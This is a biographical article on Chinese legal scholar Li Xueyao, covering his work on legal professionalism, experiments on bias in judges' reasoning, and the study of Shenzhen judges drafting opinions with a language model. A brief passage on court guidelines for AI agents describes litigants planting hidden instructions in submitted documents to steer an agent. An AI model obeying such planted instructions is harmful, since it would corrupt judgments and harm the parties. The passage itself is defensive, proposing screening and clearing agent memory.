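# Li Xueyao: career and work on AI and law

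## Education, posts and early work on lawyers

Li Xueyao (李学尧) is a Chinese legal scholar and a professor at the KoGuan School of Law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU). Researchers on AI and law cite him for two works. Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2025) is about a Shenzhen court that generates judicial opinions with a large language model (an AI system trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language). *人工智能伦理的法律性质* ("The legal nature of AI ethics", 2024) is about how a legal system can take up ethical rules for AI.

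### Career

Li earned his three law degrees at Zhejiang University: a bachelor's in international economic law in 1999, a master's in jurisprudence in 2002 and a doctorate in constitutional and administrative law in 2005. These dates come from his English staff page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU), *Li Xueyao*, which also lists him as an exchange student at Kyoto University's law school in the summer of 2002. His doctoral supervisor was the legal theorist Sun Xiaoxia (孙笑侠), whom he thanks in the author's note to Li (2005), *法律职业主义* ("Legal Professionalism"). The same note describes Li as a lecturer at SJTU, but the staff page omits that post and dates the start of his employment there to a year later.

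| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Lecturer, SJTU law school |
| June 2006 – August 2009 | Postdoctoral researcher, China University of Political Science and Law |
| August 2006 – December 2012 | Associate professor, SJTU law school |
| March – September 2008 | Visiting scholar, Supreme People's Court |
| November 2009 | Visiting scholar, Cambridge University |
| May 2010 – May 2011 | Visiting scholar, Yale Law School |
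| From January 2013 | Professor, SJTU law school |
| December 2014 – August 2016 | Dean and professor, law school of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics |
| 2018 – 2019 | Visitor, Harvard Law School |

Li did his postdoctoral research while working at SJTU, and his deanship falls within his professorship, for which the staff page gives no end date. While at the Supreme People's Court, he also joined a court-sponsored research project on the cost and efficiency of justice.

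The newest entries on the staff page date from 2019, and none of them concerns AI. The page is therefore good evidence for his career up to that year, but it doesn't cover any posts he has held since.

### Legal professionalism

Li first wrote about lawyers. The staff page lists a 2001 article on the standing of lawyers, then several articles from 2004 and 2005 on self-regulation, the supposed crisis of the American bar and lawyers in Taiwanese politics. The article *法律职业主义* is the fullest statement of this early work. It refers readers to Li's doctoral thesis, "Beyond Legal Professionalism", for parts of the argument. In 2007 Li published a book, also titled *法律职业主义*.

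A coming revision of China's Lawyers Law prompted the article, because the drafters had to decide what kind of occupation lawyers belong to. The official answer had changed several times. In 1950 the Ministry of Justice dissolved the old lawyers' organizations. Regulations of 1980 made lawyers "state legal workers", the government began to allow cooperative law firms in 1988, and the Lawyers Law of 1996 made lawyers legal workers for "society". By 2000 a State Council document classed them as intermediaries. Li sees these changes as a move from statism, under which the state employs lawyers and distributes their services, to commercialism, under which legal service is a business like any other. Professionalism, the dominant idea in the West, had played little part in official thinking since 1950.

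Li uses "legal professionalism" to mean the belief that law is a "profession" in the Western sense, with three features. Its members have expertise that rests on difficult theory as well as practical skill. Their purpose is to serve the public, and their income is a by-product of that service. They also govern themselves, through a body that admits, disciplines and protects its own members. Li sees self-government as the real goal, because an occupation that controls its members can go on to control the market for what they sell. Expertise and public service are the reasons for granting self-government.

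One argument starts from lawyers' expertise. Clients and officials cannot judge work they do not understand, and because the work is private and differs from case to case, neither the market nor a regulator can check it well. The only remaining check is lawyers' own ethical restraint, which requires them to accept a duty to the public. The other argument starts from that duty. Lawyers owe the public service either because they inherit the obligations of a privileged class or because they are the keepers of law, which liberal theory treats as a means to freedom and justice. If law is to be independent, its keepers must be independent too, and they must be skilled enough for people to use the law.

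Li argues that the two routes lead to different kinds of lawyer, although many traditional defenders of the profession thought them compatible. Under what he calls public professionalism, lawyers must stand up for justice in each case, which lets moral judgment into legal work and makes the law less predictable. Technical professionalism, also his term, keeps law and morality apart. Lawyers owe loyalty to the client and have no moral responsibility to the public, even when the client is a bad person with a bad purpose. According to Li, the technical version took over in the West with industrialization, when lawyers could no longer justify their privileges by birth and religion and had to rely on usable, repeatable skill.

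Li uses this distinction to reinterpret a debate that began in the United States in 1971, when Chief Justice Warren Burger warned of a crisis in the legal profession. He thinks the people lamenting a crisis were mostly public professionalists who were losing to technical ones, so their complaint was a dispute within professionalism. He separates it from the more radical attack by writers such as Richard Abel and Richard Posner, who see professional ideals as a cover for monopoly. They argue that long training and hard examinations raise the price of legal help without clearly raising its quality, and that the bar association serves established lawyers against newcomers and the public.

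Li takes the radical attack seriously but rejects the proposed replacements, open competition and state provision. Open competition might lower prices, but he sees no proof that markets can overcome clients' ignorance of what they are buying, and trial and error works poorly when a person's rights are at stake. The rich would also hire most of the good lawyers. State provision is expensive, and it removes the profit motive, which weakens much of a lawyer's will to fight for a client against officials. Where the rule of law is weak, officials may also end up deciding how lawyers' services are used.

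#### What Chinese lawyers thought

Li had survey data on China from October 2004, when a Zhejiang University team gave questionnaires to lawyers at a national forum in Anhui and at a training course in Hangzhou. In the two groups, 76.8% and 79.4% regarded lawyers and law firms as profit-making bodies that could seek business as companies do, and 75.9% and 77.8% called the lawyer merely a legal technician. Only 11.0% and 10.0% saw the lawyer as a guardian of social justice. Li also collected 46 articles on the lawyer's role, 38 of them by practising lawyers, and found that most denied that lawyers represent justice.

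The figures support Li's description of the bar as technical in outlook, but less firmly than their decimal places imply. He does not report the number of respondents or the response rate, and lawyers who attend forums and courses may differ from those who don't. Still, the two groups gave almost the same answers to these questions.

He was equally critical of his fellow Chinese legal scholars. He wrote that they treated the independence of the Western bar as established fact and overlooked criticism of it in the West, and that too few of them did fieldwork. He also suspected that law professors who wanted to require a law degree for entry to the profession were acting partly out of self-interest, since they taught those degrees.

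In the survey's two groups, 68.9% and 59.5% of lawyers said they wished to enter politics, and about 65% in each preferred elected leadership posts. Li contrasted this with the National People's Congress of the time, in which 8 of some 3,000 deputies were practising lawyers. He thought a few more seats would not satisfy these lawyers. He also expected competition and a growing middle class to push some younger lawyers towards defending citizens' rights (维权), and he advised the authorities to give them lawful room to work.

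#### The proposed way out

Li wanted a model that gave the market, the state and the professional community each a place, without fixing their shares in advance. He argued that where people hold different values, an ethical rule has to rest on reasons that others can accept, so people need a setting and a procedure for arguing about such rules freely. He turned to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of the "public sphere", which was modelled on the salons, newspapers and reading societies of the eighteenth century, where people met as equals and held those in power to account. Li credits Ji Weidong (季卫东), a sociologist of law then teaching in Japan, with applying the idea to lawyers.

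Li himself raises two objections to the idea. The first is that the public sphere favours educated elites, so it cannot settle the conflict between elitism and populism in Chinese debates on lawyers. The second is that Habermas's own history is one of decline, in which mass media widen public discussion but also make it easier to control. Li also does not name an institution, specify who would take part in the discussion, or explain how its results would bind a bar association or a ministry, so the proposal falls some way short of the legislative advice that the article set out to give.

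### Non-accountability

From 2007 to 2009 Li led a postdoctoral project on one part of technical professionalism, "non-accountability", as the dilemma of modern legal ethics. He published an article on it in *China Legal Science*. The staff page dates the article to the first issue of 2009, while Chinese citations give the first issue of 2010. The article's Chinese title uses 非道德性, which is closer to "amorality".

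The question is whether lawyers are morally responsible for what they do for clients. In ordinary life, someone who knowingly helps another person do wrong shares the blame. But under professional ethics, meaning the duties people have as members of an occupation, a client's bad motives may not justify refusing the case or dropping it halfway, and a lawyer who serves the client within the law may have done nothing wrong.

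Li had already set out much of the case for and against the rule in 2005. The rule protects individual rights, since people whose values differ from those of the majority, or of their lawyer, can still find representation. It also spares lawyers from having to fill several roles at once. The case against it is that law is never purely technical. A lawyer who is out for profit and excused from moral questions will tend to work for the rich and powerful without asking what they want the law for. Public trust then falls, and lawyers find their work empty. Critics go further and regard loyalty to the client as an excuse lawyers use to avoid blame.

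The disagreement is about whether a social role can relieve a person of responsibility he would otherwise have. If the legal system as a whole produces justice from one-sided advocacy, the excuse has some force, but it is weaker when only one side can afford an advocate. Li rejected a simple return to heroic public duty as utopian. The full title of his project adds "and its overcoming", which shows that he was looking for an alternative. He returns to professional ethics in his AI ethics article, where he treats it as one way that ethical norms enter law.

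### Law firms, the state and the market

In 2012 Li published two articles with co-authors in the social sciences. He and Sida Liu (刘思达) wrote in the *Fordham Law Review* about how Chinese law firms survived the financial crisis. He and Cheng Jinhua (程金华) wrote about Chinese lawyers under state intervention, market transition and social change between 1980 and 2010.

Both men had skills suited to the fieldwork that Li had said was lacking. Liu, who is not the John Zhuang Liu who co-wrote the Shenzhen study, is a sociologist of the professions. His *职业自主性与国家干预* ("Professional autonomy and state intervention") surveys Western research, criticizes the British and American mainstream for neglecting the state, and proposes a theory of how professions compete and how the state regulates that competition. Cheng received a doctorate in law from Yale in 2011 and specializes in empirical legal studies,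 according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Jinhua CHENG*. Li was a visitor at Yale during the last year of Cheng's doctorate.

In 2013 Li gave a paper in Boston that also dealt with the state's role in shaping the legal profession. In 2016 he, Liu and Wang Zhizhou published an article on the internationalization of Chinese legal education.

### Research centers and the turn to technology

Ji Weidong, whose idea Li had borrowed in 2005, came to SJTU as dean of law in September 2008, according to Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*. Li had been there for about three years by then. Ji remained dean until 2018. He heads the university's China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and its Center for AI Governance and Law, and he edited a book on legal change in the age of AI in 2020, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Ji Weidong*.

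The staff pages of Li and Ji list no joint publication and no post for Li in either of Ji's centers, so they give no evidence that Li's interest in AI came from those centers. The closest documented link is Cheng, who joined SJTU in 2016 and became vice dean of Ji's institute in 2019.

Li directs the Law and Cognitive Science Center, the first of his roles listed on the Shanghai Jiao Tong University page. He led a university project on cognitive science and law in 2011 and 2012, and from 2015 he held a national grant for empirical research on trust in the courts. His experiments with judges date from the same period.

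A 2017 project on science and technology legislation for the Shanghai People's Congress, the city's legislature, is the earliest sign in his listed work of an interest in how law should deal with new technology. It came about seven years before the AI ethics article. The page marks the project as still running but lists no draft law or publication connected with it.

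## Experiments on how Chinese judges decide and give reasons

Technical professionalism, as Li described it in 2005, depends on the claim that people with legal training can keep the law apart from their personal feelings and moral views. Judges are a good group for testing this claim because the law specifies what they must disregard. An extra-legal factor is anything that sways a judge even though the law excludes it, such as dislike of a defendant.

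Scholars disagree about how far training protects judges from such factors. John Zhuang Liu, who later became Li's co-author, set out the dispute in his University of Chicago dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). Many experiments show judges making the same errors as lay people. However, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that training and experience give judges some resistance to bias, though only in decisions that involve legal reasoning.

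Asking judges directly doesn't establish how they decide. When Liu asked a group of them how often feelings towards litigants influenced their decisions, 12.5% answered "never" and 60.9% "only in extreme circumstances". Real cases are also difficult to study. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments in this field, points out that courts keep their deliberations confidential, and that it may be unethical to experiment on people whose welfare is at stake in a real case. Researchers therefore often use invented cases.

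In a vignette experiment, judges read a short case and decide it. The researcher randomly assigns each judge one of two versions that differ in a single detail. The two groups should then be alike on average, so if their decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the detail is the cause. The difference is a bias if the law treats that detail as irrelevant.

Li's earliest listed publication on the psychology of judging is "Fluency on the Judicial Decision Making" (2014), written with Ge Yan, He Juntao and Qin Yulin for *Social Science in China*. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's listing does not describe its participants, method or result. Fluency is how easily a person reads and processes material. It has no legal weight, so any effect on a decision would be extra-legal.

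Research on other people doesn't clearly predict the direction of such an effect. Liu cites psychological work in which clearer information reduces mental effort and is associated with more calculating, less impulsive moral judgments. Yet in one of his own experiments, more technical legal language had a similar result. Judges decided the case of a businessman who killed an innocent person to save himself and his nephew from kidnappers. Those who read the arguments in the more technical language decided more cautiously, although the wording added no information. Liu attributes this to legal language putting some distance between the judge and the story.

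### One vignette, step by step

For one experiment in his dissertation, Liu recruited 145 serving judges from Zhejiang Province in September 2016, while they were attending short courses at the Judges College in Hangzhou. They took part during class time, on their own laptops, tablets or phones.

The judges first read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. The men fled on a motorcycle, and she drove after them to get her wallet back. During the chase she negligently hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died of his injuries. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defense, which meant acquittal, or had gone too far, which meant a conviction for manslaughter. They also set a sentence.

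Some judges also read that the woman was a government official, that the 80,360 yuan she had lost came from a bribe she had solicited that day, and that another court would try the bribery separately. The bribe has no bearing on whether she defended herself lawfully. Liu included it to make the judges dislike her, adapting the method from *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), which tested whether judges follow the law or their feelings about litigants.

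Among judges who went straight to a decision, those who knew of the bribe gave an average sentence of 2.04 years, compared with 0.74 years for those who did not. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is evidence of bias. The judges who knew of the bribe also convicted more often (70.8% against 55.6%), but with only 24 and 27 judges in the two groups, chance could easily explain that difference.

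### How judges justify a biased decision

A judge who gives the woman a longer sentence because she took a bribe can hardly give that as a reason. In an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, which Liu describes, judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but in their written reasons they discussed precedent, law and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

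*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) examined how judges give acceptable legal reasons for decisions they reached on other grounds. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, Liu and Li first confirmed the earlier finding that extra-legal factors can influence decisions. They then showed that judges may use several legal techniques to justify the result. The case of the woman in the car can illustrate each technique, although it comes from Liu's own research.

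- **Interpreting legal standards and concepts strategically.** "Excessive" self-defense has no exact boundary. A judge who dislikes the woman can set it lower, and one who pities her can set it higher.
- **Finessing whether a law applies.** A judge might hold that the robbery ended when the men rode off, so that the rules on self-defense no longer covered what she did.
- **Inferring or denying causation and foreseeability.** The judge can blame the death on her driving or on the robbers' flight, and can find that she should have expected a fatal crash or that she could not have done so.
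- **Drawing different conclusions from the facts.** The same account of the chase can support a finding that she was trying to recover her property or that she was reckless.

An honest judge could give any of these reasons, so a reader of a single opinion is unlikely to spot the bias. Comparing groups of judges can reveal it. If judges who know an irrelevant fact find causation more often than judges who don't, that fact has affected their legal reasoning. But the comparison can't identify which judges were biased, because some would have found causation anyway.

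Liu and Li concluded that their findings cast doubt on "reasoned elaboration as a guarantee of judicial transparency and trustworthiness". Courts publish reasons partly so that parties and higher courts can check a decision. If the published reason is not the real one, an appeal court may examine the wrong reason. The result also complicates the case for legal professionalism. One argument for letting lawyers govern themselves is that outsiders can't judge expert work, but here the judges' expertise enabled them to hide a bias from outsiders.

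It is less clear whether judges do this knowingly. Liu and Li write of factors that judges "know they should not consider" and of "strategic" interpretation, which suggests some awareness. Engel describes a more innocent process, in which people facing unclear evidence go back and forth between the evidence and a provisional conclusion until everything fits. They can become partisan while sincerely believing they are impartial. Both processes could produce the same written opinion, but judges who conceal a bias on purpose need outside supervision, while those unaware of it may benefit from a better way of working.

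### Liu's experiments on writing reasons first

Liu tested one such way of working in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), which Li did not co-author. He asked whether judges show less bias if they must write their reasons before deciding. The dissertation contains an earlier version of the work, and its figures come from the case of the woman in the car.

Liu had some judges decide at once. Others had to write brief reasons before they could open the decision page, and a third group had to wait one minute and think about the case.

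| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap | Thinking time | Confidence in decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years | 206 seconds | 71.6% |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years | 322 seconds | 64.4% |
| Waited one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years | 284 seconds | 65.7% |

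The gap shrank by about three quarters when judges wrote their reasons first, and the enforced wait reduced it by about as much. Liu infers that writing works mainly by making judges deliberate. He also takes their lower confidence as a sign that reflection had made them doubt their first reaction.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The narrowing of the gap was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level when judges wrote reasons, and it just missed that level when they waited one minute. The wait also had almost no effect on the verdicts, where the difference in conviction rates was 14.3 percentage points among judges who waited and 15.2 among those who decided at once. Liu calls the evidence on deliberation "prima facie" and not conclusive.

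He also tested whether writing reasons makes judges ignore anything that might provoke them. The same judges sentenced a poor worker who had stolen 23,172 yuan from colleagues after his employer had delayed his pay for three months. In one version, the worker had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. That fact added 1.05 years when judges decided at once, 1.01 years when they wrote reasons first and 0.85 years when they waited. Judges who wrote reasons therefore still took into account a fact they were legally required to consider.

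Liu and Li's study of rationalization seems to suggest the opposite, since it shows reasons being used to cover up a bias. Engel compares the two findings and points to the order of the steps: judges can use reasons to justify a decision they have already made, but having to write the reasons first reduces bias.

Another experiment in Liu's dissertation tested whether judges decide differently when they write their reasons first. In the case they were given, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle had injured a pedestrian, and the law required him to pay full compensation. Of the 44 judges who decided first and explained afterwards, 14 ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first. The judges who explained afterwards were also more confident (69.4% against 56.3%). Liu suspects they had persuaded themselves that their decisions were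 right.

In this case, though, writing reasons first made judges stricter towards a man in a desperate situation. Whether that reduced bias depends on whether the law should have left room for mercy. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) examines this tension between legal rules and fairness. According to Bar-Ilan University, judges who wrote justifications tended to follow legal norms more formally and rely less on their own sense of equity.

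A Swedish experiment gives more modest support to the idea that giving reasons reduces bias. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges to assess how far a witness's earlier conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons for and against slightly reduced bias among the professional judges but had no detectable effect on the lay judges. Both groups showed little bias to begin with, so any reduction could only be small.

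Liu's 2018 article adds an experiment on delegation, in which someone other than the judge writes the reasons, as law clerks do in some courts. Delegation reinforced the bias, which fits his account of why writing helps, because a judge who hands over the drafting loses the chance to notice that an argument doesn't work. Liu and Li returned to the problem in their Shenzhen study, with an experiment on reasoning written by AI.

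### Do the results apply to real courts?

Liu's participants were not a random sample of Chinese judges. Those who decided the motorcycle case were attending a class on academic writing, and he accepts that they may have been more ambitious or better educated than their colleagues. He answers that they were randomly assigned to groups, so the comparison between groups remains sound. Random assignment supports the finding that the changed detail affected these judges, but it doesn't show that the effect would be as large among others.

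A more serious doubt is that the experiment didn't take place in a courtroom, where, as Liu acknowledges, judges have fuller case files, more time, a stronger incentive to be accurate, and procedures meant to prevent mistakes. He criticizes earlier experiments for leaving such procedures out. His own research included one of them, requiring judges to write reasons, and found that it reduced the bias. He therefore thinks the problem in real courts may be smaller than the earlier experiments implied, though he doesn't think it disappears, because some of the gap remained even when judges wrote their reasons first.

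His answer is reasonable, but it depends on whether judges in a real court work out their reasons before they decide. Liu's website could keep the decision page closed until a judge had entered some reasons. A court that requires a written opinion still can't stop a judge from making up his mind during the hearing, and he may then write the kind of opinion that Liu and Li studied in 2019. Liu also chose close cases, in which the law allows more than one answer. In a routine case with a clear rule, there is less room for bias or rationalization.

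More realistic experiments suggest that a fuller case file is not enough to remove the influence of irrelevant facts. Engel reports that judges who received complete case materials were still strongly influenced by a defendant's personal characteristics. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a full set of legal materials in an experiment on precedent. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. In the experiment, they usually read the earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on them. The precedents appeared to influence their decisions significantly, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons. Although following precedent is not a bias in the ordinary sense, the result supports Liu and Li's wider point that written reasons can be a poor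 guide to how a judge decided.

In a 2018 experiment on high-profile cases, Chen Linlin (陈林林) found that public opinion had almost no effect on Chinese judges' conclusions, although it did change how they assessed reasons that involved balancing interests. The few judges who adjusted their decisions tended to consider more factors, a style Chen calls "political". The others, whom he calls "technical", had simpler and more stable aims and were close to Li's technical professional. Chen's judges worked without outside interference, so the experiment may understate the effect of public anger on judges who face it.

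Other features of real courts are harder to assess. Engel cites an experiment in which the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate. But when Liu told judges that law students would read and discuss their decisions anonymously, he found no effect. He thinks the prospect of anonymous discussion may have been too weak to matter.

Liu does not recommend that courts change their procedures. He wants other researchers to repeat the experiments first, and he notes that written reasons take up time that both courts and litigants need. He also warns that a duty to give reasons can lead judges to write insincere opinions.

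## The study of judges using a language model in Shenzhen

Judges in Shenzhen now have a large language model write much of the reasoning in their opinions. Liu and Li studied this practice in *How do judges use large language models?*, published online in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in January 2025. They describe the court's practice as arguably the world's first systematic use of a language model to generate judicial opinions.

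Liu and Li describe a pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They claim that this pattern will last however good AI becomes and that it may make judges' errors and biases worse.

### An ordinary case in the Shenzhen system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which oversees 11 lower courts, launched its AI-assisted trial system in June 2024. The system uses a language model built for judicial work, according to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat. It covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing to drafting judgments. By March 2025 it had helped judges review the files of 170,000 cases and generated 160,000 draft judgments and similar documents.

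In an invented case that illustrates when the system is used, a woman sues a former colleague for 60,000 yuan she once transferred to him. She says it was a loan, and he says it was a gift.

When she files the claim, one module helps the judge check it against the filing requirements. Another organizes the bank records and messages in the file so the judge can read them faster. Before the hearing, the system analyses the dispute, supplies the relevant legal rules and generates a hearing outline, which would probably include whether the colleague ever promised to repay.

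Liu and Li's three steps begin after the judge hears the parties. She first decides that the money was a loan. She then confirms the key facts, and the system generates an opinion for her chosen result. The opinion perhaps relies on a message in which the colleague asked for more time. Finally, she checks the draft, strikes out another message whose date the parties dispute, and issues the judgment.

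The judge therefore decides the result before anyone writes reasons for it. But the system may already have influenced her, because the outline directs her attention during the hearing. If the outline leaves out the possibility of a gift, she may not explore it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) also describes a function that analyses statements in real time during trials.

### Will judges keep the decision?

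Liu and Li consider the pattern typical and expect it to remain stable because judges, not machines, are ultimately accountable for judgments. A better model can generate better reasoning, but a person must still be accountable for the result and therefore make the decision. In an interview for HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu also said machines were "very unlikely" to replace judges.

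Because the argument depends on a rule about responsibility, progress in AI doesn't refute it, but a change in the rule could. Katz and Zamir (2026), however, write in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* that AI may soon make such decisions itself. They compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments on the tension between rules and fairness. They had earlier studied the same tension in judges.

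#### The Supreme People's Court

Official policy in China has so far followed Liu and Li's prediction. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the Supreme People's Court ruled in December 2022 that AI may only assist in trials. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. According to Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025), Liu Guixiang, a judge on the court, had said six months earlier that final decisions must rest with humans, and had warned of bias, opacity and leaks of private data.

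The Supreme People's Court is now drafting more detailed rules. In *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (November 2026), it describes two meetings at which it consulted legislators, scholars, lawyers and government departments on the draft. The participants agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them, and that courts must put the quality of justice first and never pursue efficiency alone.

Li was one of the scholars who spoke. The court published a selection of remarks without the speakers' names, so the record doesn't show what he advised. One participant said some of the wording should leave room for future uses because the technology was changing so quickly. Another thought AI assistance raised new questions about how courts train their younger staff.

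百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, says that Shenzhen's system has assisted in more than 600,000 cases. The Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform, and 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces are trying them out. These are still a small share of China's courts, but they keep the official division of labour that Liu and Li observed in Shenzhen.

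#### Accountability on paper and in practice

A judge can remain accountable for a judgment without doing much of the work of reaching it. Li's co-author Liu has since addressed this danger. In May 2026 Meng Tianyi and Liu, under his Chinese name Liu Zhuang (刘庄), drafted *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a set of guidelines on AI agents in courts. Agents are AI programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps. The Shenzhen court adopted a system of cooperating agents in 2026.

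Meng and Liu's basic rule is that judges make decisions and agents carry them out. They warn against judges ordering an agent to "generate the judgment" without finding the facts and applying the law themselves. They also fear that judges will leave the assessment of evidence entirely to agents, which would in effect automate adjudication. They propose requiring a person to confirm every key decision and building software that refuses requests for a suggested ruling.

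The court would not need software to stop judges from delegating too much if accountability were enough to keep them in charge. Accountability gives judges a reason to check each draft, but they also have a reason to check it quickly, because their caseloads are heavy and the drafts are usually sound.

The guidelines are also not independent evidence that the prediction was right, because Liu helped to write them and the Shenzhen court was one of the bodies behind them. Another of those bodies, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, has signed a cooperation agreement with the court, according to the institute's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. Liu founded the institute's legal data group, according to his University of Hong Kong staff page, *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*.

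Systems elsewhere in China are harder to reconcile with the claim. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes experimental systems that draft a whole opinion, including the verdict, from preset templates. Judges at one court in Jiangsu Province spoke of "multiple-choice justice". Other systems issue a warning when a draft departs from earlier rulings, and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before continuing.

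Judges are legally responsible for their judgments in both Jiangsu and Shenzhen. But a judge who starts from a machine's verdict is approving a decision, whereas the judge Liu and Li describe decides first. Judges can be held accountable either way, so accountability alone can't explain why the Shenzhen order should last. It is safer to claim only that courts will probably keep a legally responsible human judge, though the stage at which judges use AI may change.

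It is also too early to call the pattern typical outside China. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% of the US judges surveyed used AI for legal research, 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or judgments. The last two percentages are small, but they suggest that American judges use AI before deciding at least as often as they use it to write up the result.

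Some legal scholars see the Shenzhen arrangement as part of a wider development. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the term "simulated judgments" for opinions to which a language model contributes while the judge keeps control and responsibility. They examine technical and procedural objections to this practice, as well as concerns about knowledge and legitimacy. They treat it as emerging in courts worldwide, which fits Liu and Li's account better than the American survey does.

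### What the caseload figures measure

Judges at the Shenzhen court handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, according to figures published by the court and cited in Zheng (2026), *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. That was 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong Province. The court said that dozens more cities would adopt the system.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change | Source |
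|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per judge per year | 495 (2024) | 744 (2025) | +50% | Zheng |
| Civil and commercial cases closed per judge per month | 33 (a year earlier) | 49 (July–September 2024) | +48.5% | Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Average time to close a case | not given | not given | 38 days shorter | Legislative Council Secretariat |
| Appeal rate | not given | not given | down 24% | Legislative Council Secretariat |

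The annual comparison doesn't isolate the system's effect, because judges were already using it in the second half of 2024. The number of cases per judge also depends on how many people sue and how many judges share the work. In the third quarter of 2024, civil and commercial cases closed rose by 31%, much less than the rise in cases closed per judge. If both figures cover the same courts and months, about 12% fewer judges handled these cases. The Chinese Academy of Engineering also puts the usual annual load at nearly 600 cases per judge, well above the 495 implied for 2024, so the sources may be counting different things.

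Caseload figures, however accurate, do not show whether the judgments were right. A judge who finishes 744 cases a year finishes about three every working day. Judges may spend some of the time they save on drafting thinking about difficult cases, but the figures suggest that they have used much of it to take on more cases.

The fall in appeals is the closest result to a measure of quality. Parties may be appealing less because judges are making fewer mistakes, or because a polished opinion is harder to attack, whether or not the result is correct. The system also helps mediators settle disputes, which could change the kinds of cases that reach judgment. A better test would be to have experienced judges assess a sample of opinions without knowing which ones AI had helped to draft.

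### Does the model reinforce what the judge believes?

Liu and Li also propose, based on research in the behavioural sciences, that working with the model may strengthen what judges already believe.

Suppose the judge in the 60,000 yuan dispute dislikes the former colleague because he was rude at the hearing. His rudeness is irrelevant to whether the money was a loan, but it pushes her towards deciding that it was. The model receives that result and generates an argument for it. The draft emphasizes the message asking for more time and leaves out a birthday greeting sent with the transfer. The judge reads an orderly argument for her own view and becomes more certain of it.

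If the judge had written the reasons herself, she might have stopped at the birthday greeting and thought again. Liu made this point in the HKU Bulletin interview, where he said that judges can easily direct a model to write anything and that this might reduce their self-reflection. In the Shenzhen procedure, the judge decides before any reasons are written and then leaves the writing to a model. Liu's earlier experiments had raised doubts about both features.

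A judge can also pass an honest mistake to the model. For example, a judge who misreads a bank record may enter the wrong sum, and the model then builds an argument on it. As a possible safeguard, the system compares the case materials and flags doubtful points for the judge to resolve. This could catch a wrong sum, but it is less likely to catch a judge's dislike of the defendant, because that doesn't appear in the case file.

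The other safeguard is the judge's revision of the draft. It works only if she reads the draft critically, which she is less likely to do if it has made her more confident.

Meng and Liu also warn of errors that start with the parties, who may submit documents that cite invented laws or cases or that contain hidden instructions meant to steer an agent. An agent with long-term memory could carry the false material into later cases. Meng and Liu therefore want courts to screen all material before it reaches an agent and to clear the agent's memory between tasks.

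#### The experiment

Liu and Li tested the second claim in an experiment with real judges and describe the result as "mixed evidence". The claim is therefore plausible but not fully supported.

A finding that AI makes judges more confident would not confirm that it reinforces their bias, because a judge can be surer of a decision without being more biased. Stronger evidence would be that an irrelevant fact, like the bribe in Liu's earlier experiment, sways judges more when a model writes their reasons than when they write their own. The HKU Bulletin reports that one line of study "has found" that AI may reinforce judicial bias, which is a firmer claim than the experiment supports.

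The effect may vary. A language model may reinforce a judge's beliefs more than a human clerk would, because a clerk who thinks the judge is wrong can object, while a model usually supplies the argument it was asked for. But judges may trust a machine's draft less. Liu and Huijun Jia published a 2026 article titled "AI Penalty in Judicial Reasoning: Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". If judges also discount reasoning they know is AI-generated, it will reinforce their beliefs less.

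#### A model in the judge's place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had a model make the whole decision. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment tested whether precedent and sympathy for a party affected the outcome. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of law students. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like a human judge, but this did not work.

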